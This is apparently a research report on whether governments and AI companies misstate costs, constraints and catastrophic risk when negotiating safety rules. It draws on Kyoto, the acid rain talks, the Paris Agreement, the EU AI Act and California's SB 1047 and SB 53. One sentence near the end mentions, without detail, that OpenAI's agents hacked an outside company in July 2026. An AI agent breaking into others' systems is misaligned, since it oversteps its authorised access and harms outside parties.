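Power companies had a reason to exaggerate costs, and some may have done so. But government forecasts were also too high, even though officials wanted the programme to look affordable. Cheaper rail freight had let many power plants switch to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, and the scrubbers that clean exhaust had become cheaper and more reliable. An honest forecaster could easily have missed both developments. The size of the forecasting error also depends on the year chosen, because the allowance price rose above $1,000 in 2005, when companies expected much stricter limits.

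*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecast and actual costs for a broader set of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The forecasts were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least 12 of the 18 inaccurate forecasts would be too high about 12 percent of the time, so the imbalance could be due to chance.

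Total costs were often lower than forecast because a rule had cut emissions less than planned. Either forecasters had misjudged the baseline or some firms had not complied. In those cases the benefits probably fell short too. Harrington and colleagues found that when the cost per unit was lower than forecast, unexpected innovation was an important cause, especially for rules that used economic incentives.

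Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that nearly all construction cost forecasts missed in the same direction, and they treated this as evidence of lying. The argument is weaker for forecasts of what regulation will cost. Innovation tends to lower costs, so honest forecasts that ignore future inventions will be too high more often than too low. Regulators also have little reason to make their own rules look expensive, though they may rely on figures from companies that do.

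### What limited misreporting

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to report their emissions every year, and teams of foreign experts reviewed the figures. Six experts spent nearly a week in Canberra in April 2008 and then questioned the Australian government for several months. As a result, Australia lowered its claimed baseline from 553.8 to 547.7 million tonnes, which reduced its five-year allowance by 33 million tonnes. But the reviewers could only correct the numbers used in the land-clearing clause, not remove the clause itself, which was worth about 142 million tonnes a year.

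Reviewers could also refer a country to a committee that enforced the treaty. After a review in 2016, the committee found that Ukraine had broken the reporting requirements, according to the UNFCCC.

Satellites helped most with land use. Australia's early estimates of land clearing relied partly on rough assessments on the ground, which officials increasingly replaced with satellite images. But an image of cleared land doesn't show exactly how much carbon the soil and trees released. In 2001, some estimates had Russia's forests absorbing as much as 184 million tonnes of carbon a year, while others had them releasing as much as 69 million. Over five years, the gap between those estimates added up to as much as the largest estimate of the Russian and Ukrainian surplus. Victor and colleagues suggested limiting trade to emissions that monitors could measure reliably, which at the time meant carbon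 dioxide from fossil fuels.

In 2012, negotiators also reduced the reward for a weak target by limiting how many permits a country could use in Kyoto's second period, to prevent a new surplus. The limit applied without anyone having to show that a baseline was dishonest. Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs* reported that Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan fought the decision.

European governments dealt with claims about costs more directly in the acid rain talks that produced a 1994 sulphur treaty. They used RAINS, a computer model from an international research institute in Austria, to estimate what each country would pay to cut its emissions and where the pollution would land. The method was the same for every country, so although a government could dispute the data used for its own country, an unusually high cost would stand out against its neighbours' figures. A network of monitoring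 stations also measured the sulphur that crossed borders. The model made costs harder to exaggerate, but some governments were still unwilling to pay them and accepted weaker targets than those calculated with the model.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

Observers can check a climate baseline against later emissions, at least roughly. The check is most reliable when the baseline is a past year. A business-as-usual projection is harder to check because it describes a world without new policies, so Turkey could argue that its emissions fell below the projection because its policies worked. A stated probability of catastrophe is far harder to check. Suppose one developer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 1 percent and another at 10 percent. The first gives a 99 percent chance of no catastrophe and the second gives 90 percent, so a decade without one would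 favour the lower estimate by odds of only 1.1 to 1.

Scientists published most of the evidence about the danger of climate change, and the governments in these cases gained by misstating what they would emit or what they could afford. AI developers privately hold some of the evidence about the danger of AI itself, so the climate record offers little guidance on how often they misstate their beliefs about catastrophe.

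The climate comparison is more useful for claims about what safety would cost. The closest AI equivalents of abatement costs are the staff time and computing power needed for a required test, audit fees, the months of delay to a release and the revenue lost during that delay. A regulator can compare a developer's predictions of these with the actual figures once a rule takes effect. But if a test turned out much quicker than the developer had predicted, the reason could be better testing tools rather than exaggeration.

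Regulators could also follow the acid rain talks and ask every developer to estimate the cost of the same test using the same method. An exaggerated estimate would then stand out, unless all the developers exaggerated together. This would be harder than estimating the cost of sulphur controls, because there are few frontier developers and their systems differ. Safety also has no standard unit like a tonne of sulphur, so a regulator could not easily tell whether two expensive tests had improved safety by the same amount.

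Baselines would matter if an agreement limited computing power. Suppose a developer plans to use 10 units of computing power next year but announces a plan to use 15. It could then accept a "30 percent cut" and still have 10.5. Measuring cuts from past use would prevent this, but developers who saw the agreement coming would have a reason to use more beforehand. Some refrigerant factories similarly increased production in the years that set their baselines. A fixed ceiling for everyone would avoid both problems, though the parties would still have to agree on its level.

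## Do governments use domestic constraints to push safety costs onto others?

Governments do try to get better terms by citing domestic constraints, such as a parliament that would reject a deal. The best-documented cases come from climate talks. In AI talks, governments have cited their industries more often than their legislatures, and there is little evidence on whether any of them was bluffing.

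### Why tied hands can help

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain from being unable to concede. Humphreys's *Strategic Ratification* quotes Schelling's example of an executive branch that negotiates within limits fixed by law, when the legislature won't meet in time to change them. The other side can see that asking for more is pointless.

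Suppose that A and B are now countries, and that the joint safety programme still costs 60 and is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. If they split the net gain of 40 equally, A pays 40, B pays 20, and each is 20 better off. But if A's legislature will ratify a payment of no more than 30, B pays the other 30 because it would otherwise go without the programme. B's gain falls from 20 to 10, while A's rises from 20 to 30.

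In 1988, the political scientist Robert Putnam developed this idea into a theory of "two-level games", in which negotiators bargain with each other while each also has to win approval at home. He called the set of deals that would pass at home a country's win-set. A small win-set can get a country better terms, but it also makes failure more likely. For example, if both legislatures cap their payments at 20, the two countries can raise only 40, and they lose a programme worth 100 to them.

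A legislature can help its negotiator even if it would prefer any deal to none. Most earlier models assumed that such a legislature would approve any deal, so requiring its approval made no difference. Humphreys lets the legislature reject an acceptable deal and wait for a better one, and finds that the need for ratification then helps the negotiator in all but extreme cases. For example, A's legislature might refuse to pay 40 for a programme it values at 60 if it expected the talks to reopen.

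### Choosing a negotiator who cares less

Voters can get a similar advantage by electing someone less worried than they are, which economists call strategic delegation. Suppose A's voters value the programme at 60 but elect a leader who values it at 40. The two leaders now see a gain of only 20 and split it equally, so each country pays 30. A's voters still value the programme at 60, so they gain 30 instead of 20.

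B's voters can respond by electing a leader who values the programme at 20. A then pays 40 and B pays 20, as they would if both leaders shared their voters' views. But the two leaders together now value the programme at 60, which only just covers its cost, so a slightly more sceptical leader on either side would end it. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005) found in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting* that in the extreme case, voters elect politicians who give the environment no weight, and the resulting agreement achieves nothing.

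A leader chosen this way doesn't have to lie, because she believes what she says. The tactic is therefore almost impossible to detect from her statements. Probably few voters reason this way about a treaty, but a president choosing an envoy could.

The economist Bård Harstad showed in *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (2010) that the effect of a reluctant representative also depends on the voting rule. Reluctance helps a country when every member must agree, but can hurt it when a majority is enough. Suppose a country wants two others to accept a common safety standard, and one asks for 15 in compensation while the other asks for 5. Under unanimity it has to pay both. Under majority rule it needs only one more vote, so it pays the country asking for 5, and the other gets nothing but still has to meet the standard. Voters who expect a majority vote therefore have a reason to choose a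 more enthusiastic representative.

A country can also create a real constraint by failing to prepare. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) explains that countries that have invested little in green technology find emission limits expensive and hold out for easier terms, while those that have invested get smaller emission allowances. Countries that foresee this invest less. By the same logic, a government that expected talks on AI testing might put off building a testing agency, then truthfully say it couldn't meet a strict standard.

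### When the tactic fails

The tactic is less reliable when both sides use it. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) models a negotiation in which both sides are constrained. A negotiator with a high constraint gets a better deal against one with a low or medium constraint than if neither were constrained, but this result can reverse when the negotiators have incomplete information.

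Doubt about whether a constraint is real can ruin a deal. Suppose A says its legislature will pay no more than 30, and B thinks the claim is true with probability *p*. If B accepts, it gains 10. If B insists that A pay 40, it gains 20 when A is bluffing and nothing when A is telling the truth, for an average of 20(1 − *p*). B should therefore insist whenever it thinks a bluff is more likely than not. If B insists and A was telling the truth, the deal fails, and B loses 10 and A loses 30. Letting B check the claim, perhaps by giving it access to the legislators, would expose a false constraint and make a true one more persuasive.

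Side payments can also defeat the tactic. If A's government can offer B something worth 10 without its legislature's approval, such as easier access to advanced chips, B can demand that in return for paying 30. Both countries then gain 20 again. If both legislatures cap payments at 20, a third country that benefits from the programme could rescue the deal by supplying the missing 20.

### The Senate's warning before Kyoto

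In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto climate conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, *S. Res. 98* (1997), which set two conditions for signing any new climate agreement. Developing countries had to accept scheduled limits on emissions in the same period as rich ones, and the agreement could not seriously harm the American economy. The resolution wasn't legally binding, but the US can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present vote for it.

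American negotiators went to Kyoto with their hands apparently tied by a Senate resolution, but they agreed to a treaty that broke its first condition. The treaty required the United States to cut emissions to 7 percent below 1990 levels, while developing countries accepted no limits. Senator Robert Byrd, the resolution's co-sponsor, told the Senate in January 1998 that China's answer had been "an unambiguous 'no'", according to the Congressional Record (1998). He saw virtually no chance that the Senate would approve the treaty. President Clinton never submitted it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

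The constraint was real, so why did the negotiators agree to a treaty that ignored it? Hovi, Sprinz and Bang (2010), in *Why the United States did not become a party to the Kyoto Protocol*, put three explanations to 26 German, Norwegian and American participants and observers:

- Other delegations thought the Senate was bluffing.
- European governments preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it.
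- The Clinton administration had given up on the Senate and wanted a treaty that made it look climate-friendly.

The third explanation received the most support, though some interviewees criticised it harshly. The first also received considerable support, and the second received the least.

Foreign negotiators had some reason to suspect a bluff. Byrd later said the resolution was meant to strengthen the administration's hand in the talks. McLean and Stone write in *The Kyoto Protocol* that European negotiators saw it as a bargaining tactic and assumed that Clinton could "bully, bargain or buy" enough senators. Byrd may have been sincere about the conditions, but a legislature that openly tries to help its negotiators gives other governments a reason to doubt the conditions it sets.

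A declassified American memo from before the conference, published by the National Security Archive, a research group, partly supports the third explanation. It shows that officials knew even their own draft language on developing countries fell short of the Senate's standards. But the memo also proposed that developing countries make commitments in a second stage, so some officials may still have hoped to satisfy the Senate. The administration did pursue such commitments after Kyoto. In November 1998 it signed the treaty within 24 hours of Argentina's president announcing that his country would accept a target.

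In its resolution, the Senate had asked for something other countries wouldn't give. In the example's terms, A's legislature had capped its payment at 30, but B's cap was well below the remaining 30. American negotiators did win the right to trade emission permits and to earn credits from projects abroad, both of which made cuts cheaper. It is hard to credit the Senate with these concessions, since neither was in the resolution. The American target was also close to the European Union's 8 percent cut and Japan's 6 percent, so the threat of rejection didn't obviously win the United States a smaller cut. In the end the United States avoided the treaty's burden by staying out of it.

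### One word in the Paris Agreement

The tactic worked much better in 2015. In the final draft of the Paris Agreement, developed countries "shall" continue to lead with economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while developing countries "should" step up their efforts. Secretary of State John Kerry threatened to withdraw American support unless "shall" became "should". American officials argued that a binding target would require the Senate's approval. The conference's secretariat then called "shall" a typographical error and changed it to "should", so nobody had to reopen the talks.

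Lange concludes in *Foreign Relations Law As a Bargaining Tool* that the threat was credible. Republicans controlled the Senate, and negotiators remembered Kyoto. Months earlier, the French foreign minister had told African delegates that the agreement had to avoid Congress because Congress would refuse it.

But the legal constraint was less clear than American officials suggested. The legal scholar David Wirth argued that the president might already have enough authority to accept the word "shall", and American courts usually decline to rule on such questions. The administration also had its own reason to dislike the sentence, because it wanted to end the sharp distinction between the duties of rich and poor countries. Lange doesn't think the Americans tricked anyone. They had a plausible constraint that happened to require what they already wanted, and they didn't look for a way around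 it.

The change weakened the agreement for every country, so much of the burden probably fell on people harmed by climate change rather than on a rival government. A domestic constraint can reduce total safety as well as change who bears the burden of providing it.

Lange argues that the tactic works only if other countries need the state's participation and believe that a domestic body would block the deal. Large emitters easily meet the first condition, but few countries have a body with the US Senate's record of rejecting treaties.

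### Do claimed constraints usually win concessions?

The evidence is mixed. McLean and Stone found no sign that countries facing harder ratification got more generous emission limits, either at Kyoto or when negotiators revised the terms in Marrakesh in 2001. Belonging to the European Union, or having applied to join, better predicted the limit a country accepted and whether it ratified.

Yet McLean and Stone also describe Russia's threat not to ratify as a powerful source of leverage. Russia had this leverage because the treaty could not take effect without Russia once the United States had left. A statistical comparison of countries' ratification rules could easily miss this.

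Studies of the European Union find more support for Schelling. *Bringing Parliaments Back In* (König and Slapin, 2004) examines the talks that led to the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam. Governments did best when they were moderately divided and their parliaments were hawkish, meaning less willing to accept further European integration. Highly divided governments did poorly.

In everyday European lawmaking, governments rarely have a ratification vote to cite. Bailer and Schneider (2006) studied 66 proposals and found that domestic constraints didn't improve a government's results. Johansson, in *Negotiations as Usual*, objects that they mostly measured fixed features of each country's parliament, not whether negotiators mentioned a constraint. He interviewed 36 negotiators and used a survey of 249. Other negotiators saw those who often cited domestic constraints as more influential, especially where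 decisions required unanimity. This did not hold for small states.

Johansson's result is about perceived influence. Negotiators who care most about an issue may also both mention constraints and push harder. He found that negotiators cited constraints mainly to explain which issues mattered most to them, so they could trade concessions. Many such claims are probably honest and useful to both sides.

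Governments can also promise to act only if others do. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) tested such promises in three experiments across ten major emitters. Only unconditional pledges increased public support for ambitious policy in other countries. A government that offers to slow AI development only if its rival does the same may therefore win little support from the rival's public, although the experiments tested climate pledges and didn't measure how negotiators respond.

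### What governments have said in AI talks

A legislature can block an international agreement only if the agreement needs its approval. The declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025 were political statements that needed no ratification, so no government could truthfully say that its parliament prevented it from signing.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to press reports during the talks, the United States pushed to limit it to public bodies. The final text lets each country choose whether to apply its duties to private companies or address their risks in other ways. An American claim that the Senate would reject anything stronger would have been credible. But the administration may simply have wanted to protect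 American companies, and the reports don't establish which motive mattered more.

Competitiveness played a larger part in the final talks on the EU's AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. They proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a promising young French developer, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against strict rules.

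Their concern about industry had a real basis, since both companies were far smaller than their American competitors. But it didn't stop the three governments from accepting binding rules for general-purpose models. The deal reached in December included such rules, and all 27 member states endorsed it in February 2024. The strictest duties apply by default to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and Mistral's models at the time were thought to fall below that threshold. Most of the initial burden therefore fell on American companies. This doesn't prove that the three governments intended that result, because a rule written only to cover the most capable models would have had the same effect.

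At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration that about 60 other parties supported, and neither government's explanation relied on domestic constraints. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. He was stating his government's preference and didn't claim that anyone at home was preventing it from signing. The British government said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security.

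There is no evidence in any of these cases that governments used domestic constraints tactically. To show that they did, a researcher would need an internal document like the American memo from before Kyoto.

A treaty limiting how developers train AI would give the United States a much better opportunity to use the tactic. Other countries would need its participation, and they would have good reason to fear that the Senate would reject the treaty. China's negotiators could not credibly claim that their legislature might do the same, because it routinely approves its leaders' proposals. They might face real resistance from officials or state-backed companies, but foreigners would find that resistance hard to verify.

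Some constraints are easier to check. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. One reason it gave was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. Anyone could confirm that the standards were late, but not that companies needed a delay of that length.

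## Did AI companies play down the risk when binding rules came close?

Most leading AI companies resisted binding safety rules between 2023 and 2026, but usually without describing the danger as smaller than before. OpenAI is a partial exception. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded less worried in 2025 than in 2023, and in that time he went from proposing licences for powerful models to opposing government approval before release. Anthropic kept warning of catastrophe, while Meta's leaders had never sounded very worried.

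Two California bills are a useful test because both put their main safety duties on developers of the largest models, giving those developers a reason to call the risk small.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called in a one-sentence statement for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, lists Altman and his co-founder Wojciech Zaremba as signers, along with Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, did not.

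The statement gave no probability and proposed no rule, so these executives could sign it and later oppose any particular law without contradicting it. But it records what they were willing to say when no American legislature was close to regulating catastrophic risk.

Some of them had said similar things years earlier. In 2014 Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and in 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". Neither man was selling an AI model or facing an AI bill at the time, so a wish to shift safety burdens poorly explains those remarks.

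### Altman's two appearances before the Senate

Two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that companies building the most powerful models should have them tested internally and externally before release. To make sure they did, he suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*).

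Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous," according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) of the hearing.

The two positions are not exact opposites. Cruz was asking about a heavy-handed, European-style system, and Altman's answer was mostly about access to training data, chips and infrastructure, which a safety licence need not restrict. He also told another senator that self-regulation was not enough. But he did not suggest a lighter licence instead, and his written testimony proposed no licence at all. When a senator asked whether the federal standards agency, NIST, needed to set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it", though he added that it could be helpful.

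Altman's stated view of the danger changed less than his policy position. Even in 2023 he wrote that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks". In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) predicted that the good from AI would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". The later claim is more optimistic because it covers far more powerful future systems. But he also expected AI to match people in many fields before President Trump left office, and said it would create "new risk areas".

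The change in tone is easier to see outside Congress. The Future of Life Institute contrasts Altman's 2023 remark that the worst case was "lights out for all of us" with his 2025 essay, where he expected the arrival of superhuman AI to feel "impressive but manageable".

Altman explained his change of policy to the senators by saying that, as he had "learned more about how the world works", he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far. He could have changed his mind about regulation while thinking a catastrophe just as likely as before. He may also have become less worried about AI, since hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT by then without a catastrophe. But even if OpenAI's estimate of the risk had fallen, in November 2025 the company still described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and discussed whether the whole field should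 slow down.

The change of audience explains more of the difference between Altman's 2023 and 2025 testimony. The senators who led the 2023 hearing wanted to regulate AI and regretted not regulating social media. Cruz opened the 2025 hearing, called "Winning the AI Race", by attacking European rules. Altman then set aside his prepared remarks, said that Cruz had inspired him, and told a story about growing up with the American internet. He could have held the same beliefs at both hearings and told each committee the part its members wanted to hear.

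Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, writes in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025) that he believed Altman at the time "but I probably shouldn't have". If Marcus is right, Altman may have been insincere about supporting regulation rather than about the danger. Proposing a licence committed OpenAI to nothing unless Congress acted, and no licensing bill was close to passing. His warning, however, matched what he had been saying since 2015.

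### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Marcus's best evidence is that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act while Altman was asking Congress for regulation. Perrigo (2023) published the central document, a white paper that OpenAI sent to European officials, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI wrote in the white paper, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system."

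The evidence that OpenAI played down a risk to escape a rule is weaker than it looks. "High-risk" was a legal category in the draft law that covered uses such as hiring and education, and it had little to do with extinction. GPT-3 was also much weaker than its successors, so OpenAI probably believed its claim, and the claim was probably true. The white paper dates from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out and eight months before Altman's testimony, so it doesn't show OpenAI giving Congress and Brussels different accounts of the same model at the same time.

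In the month he testified, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the law, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. His claim was about the burden of the law, and his quick retreat suggests he had exaggerated that burden.

OpenAI said it had written the paper at the request of European policymakers. It also accepted some binding rules, supporting a compromise that put lighter duties on "foundation models". Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that the company boasted of its safety measures but objected to proposals to make them a legal minimum.

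Google and Microsoft had asked for the burden to fall on businesses that used AI for risky purposes rather than on the companies that built the general-purpose model. They could make that argument however large or small they thought the risk was. Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025).

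The companies split again in 2025 over a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, according to *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a critic's overview of the industry's lobbying.

### Two letters about SB 1047

California's SB 1047 came much closer to imposing costs on these companies. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train or used a great deal of computing power. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could enable mass-casualty events or attacks on infrastructure. The state Senate approved it 32–1 in May 2024.

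In letters written on August 21, 2024, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, while Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain.

Neither company denied the danger. OpenAI endorsed the bill's aim of safe development and treated chemical, biological and nuclear risks as matters of national security, which it thought federal agencies should handle. It did not estimate how large those risks were or how soon they might arrive, and it spent more of the letter on innovation and California's economy. Anthropic was more specific, writing that serious misuse could be possible in "as little as 1-3 years".

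They also disagreed about whether California should wait for federal rules. OpenAI wanted one set of federal rules in place of a "patchwork of state laws", partly to preserve America's lead over China. Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be better in theory, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

OpenAI said it supported three federal bills, which it described as backing the government's AI Safety Institute, widening access to research resources and funding AI education. None of those aims would require OpenAI to test a model or delay a release. Its preference for federal regulation may have been sincere, but acting on it would have spared the company a near-term burden.

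The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving state agencies power to enforce safety plans. But that objection applies to almost any state law on catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's complaints were about the drafting. It had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they met many of its requests. They dropped a proposed state office that would have issued detailed guidance, and they narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Anthropic then viewed the bill more favourably and still described the danger as serious. A company using the drafting as an excuse to oppose the bill would more likely have found new faults. But the amendments also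 reduced Anthropic's own burden, so its change of position doesn't show how much of a burden it would have accepted for safety.

Meta, Google and Microsoft also wrote to legislators. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes letters in which Meta predicted that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California" and Google said it would make the state "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta shared the goal of safe development but objected to "standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". These claims concern the bill's economic effects and feasibility, and a company could make them whether it thought the danger large or small.

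Some opponents exaggerated how much the bill would hurt developers. The bill made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, but more than 130 startup founders signed a letter warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Opponents also said that compliance could ruin startups, although the $100 million threshold excluded nearly all of them. They had a better argument that the bill could hurt startups indirectly, because many build on free models that companies such as Meta might stop releasing if they feared liability.

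Musk broke with the other large developers and endorsed the bill. xAI was probably big enough for the bill to cover it, so he was likely supporting rules for his own company as well as its rivals. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### SB 53 and the campaign against state laws

After the veto, Newsom appointed experts to recommend a new approach, which led to SB 53, the transparency law California adopted in 2025. Wiener's State Senate office said in a press release that the bill turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. A company could therefore think the safety practices were worthwhile and still oppose the bill, because it would lose the freedom to abandon them later.

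Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 but repeated that it would prefer federal rules. It had already expressed this preference in its letter about SB 1047, although the Future of Life Institute treats it as a departure from Anthropic's earlier support for state action. In KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Dario Amodei said the tests in the previous year's bill had seemed "too rigid" for a fast-moving field. He liked that the new bill distinguished between large and small companies, because he didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

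Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom a month before Anthropic's endorsement. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), proposed that California accept compliance with outside frameworks as compliance with its own law. OpenAI had already signed up to the European code, so the proposal would have added little to its existing duties. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that state rules could "slow innovation without improving safety". The Future of Life Institute recorded OpenAI as having no public stance on SB 53, while *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* counts it as an opponent. Since Lehane's proposal would have replaced many of the bill's duties, it seems fair to call OpenAI an opponent of the bill as written.

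TechNet, a trade group that represents Google, argued that SB 53's reporting requirements could expose trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses. Meta took no position until the legislature had passed the bill, then called it a step in the right direction. xAI took no public position.

The companies were also asking Washington to override, or preempt, state laws. When the Trump administration invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan in 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state regulation, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations*. OpenAI also argued that if Chinese developers could train on any data and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Google asked for federal leadership on copyright, export controls and development standards, and warned that state rules could hinder innovation. Meta also campaigned for preemption that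 year, while Anthropic opposed federal efforts to block state laws.

The worry about a patchwork is reasonable, because a developer that must file different reports in dozens of states pays more for the same safety. But it doesn't explain opposition to a single federal licence. At the May 2025 hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agreed with Altman about prior approval and said such requirements, "including at state levels", would slow innovation. In 2023, Microsoft had called for licensing the most capable models, so its position on federal rules had shifted in the same direction as OpenAI's.

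Industry figures then pledged money to the campaign. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* describes three political committees announced in August and September 2025. Leading the Future claimed more than $100 million in funding and involved Lehane and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta promised tens of millions of dollars to each of the other two, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project. These amounts are pledges, and the committees may have spent more or less.

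Even so, sums of this size are better evidence of what the funders wanted than a signature on a one-sentence statement. They show strong opposition to some kinds of regulation. They are much weaker evidence of what the funders believed about catastrophe, because a worried executive might still think state laws would do more harm than good.

### Where each company stood

The table compares what company leaders said about catastrophic risk with how their companies responded to proposed rules.

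| Company | Stated risk | Response to binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Warned throughout | Sought changes to SB 1047, then cautiously favoured it; endorsed SB 53; opposed preemption in 2025 |
| OpenAI | Warned in 2023; more optimistic by 2025, though still called the risk potentially catastrophic | Proposed licensing in 2023; opposed SB 1047; sought a way around SB 53; supported preemption |
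| Google | Google DeepMind's leaders warned; Google's chief executive stressed opportunity | Opposed SB 1047; its trade group opposed SB 53; supported preemption |
| Meta | Mostly dismissed extinction risk throughout | Lobbied against SB 1047; mildly approved of SB 53 after it passed; supported preemption |
| Microsoft | Its technology chief signed the 2023 statement | Supported licensing in 2023; opposed prior approval in 2025 |
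| xAI | Musk warned throughout | Musk backed SB 1047; no public position on SB 53 |

Google's mixed message on AI risk comes from different people. In October 2023 Hassabis said the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said "the biggest risk could be missing out". Google owns DeepMind and its lobbying was closer to Pichai's emphasis, so Hassabis's warnings are a poor guide to the estimate of risk that Google acts on. The difference between the two statements isn't evidence that either man changed his mind or misreported his views.

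Meta's statements were convenient for a company that gives away its models' weights, but their timing doesn't seem to have depended on legislation. Its head of global affairs compared the alarm about AI to a "moral panic" in 2023, before SB 1047 existed. LeCun called fears of extinction "complete B.S." in October 2024, after the bill had failed. Sincere scepticism explains this consistency at least as well as bargaining does. Zuckerberg did take some dangers seriously, and said that concern about bioweapons "makes a lot of sense".

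Quotations like these come mostly from the Future of Life Institute's compilation. They show what leaders said on particular occasions, but not whether a company's warnings became rarer or milder overall. To measure that, a researcher would need to score every public statement for the severity and likelihood of the danger it describes, then compare months when a costly bill was pending with months when none was.

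### Stronger warnings and weaker promises in 2026

By mid-2026, some companies were talking more about catastrophe while weakening their safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, and that some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Yet months before the louder calls of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis had said he would support a pause. All three wanted this only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

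A sincerely worried company might well take this position, but so might an unworried one, since rivals were unlikely to meet the condition soon. So the endorsements are weak evidence of concern. The broken pledges are stronger evidence, but mainly of how little the companies were willing to sacrifice on their own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) warned that the voluntary system might be eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

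The institute's reviewers also found that reassuring public messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. This mismatch concerns how careful the companies claim to be. A developer can overstate its caution while being honest about how dangerous the technology is, and a regulator would need different evidence to detect misstatements about each.

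OpenAI had meanwhile softened its opposition to state laws. On August 28, OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of a California bill to protect children who use companion chatbots, which had little to do with catastrophe. *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (Nair, 2026) reports that on September 9 the company also endorsed bills that did address catastrophic risk, including one on independent assessments of AI risk. OpenAI's objection to a patchwork of state laws therefore seems to have depended on the particular law, or to have weakened after its agents hacked an outside company in July.

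Critics suspected another motive. One told Fortune (2026) that tougher requirements could create a "moat" protecting established companies from newer ones. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier, warning that small companies should not face burdens meant for large ones. But Nair also reports that OpenAI was lobbying for national rules that would exempt startups and open-weight models. That exemption would let many of its smaller rivals avoid the cost.

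## Do AI companies overstate the risk to burden their rivals?

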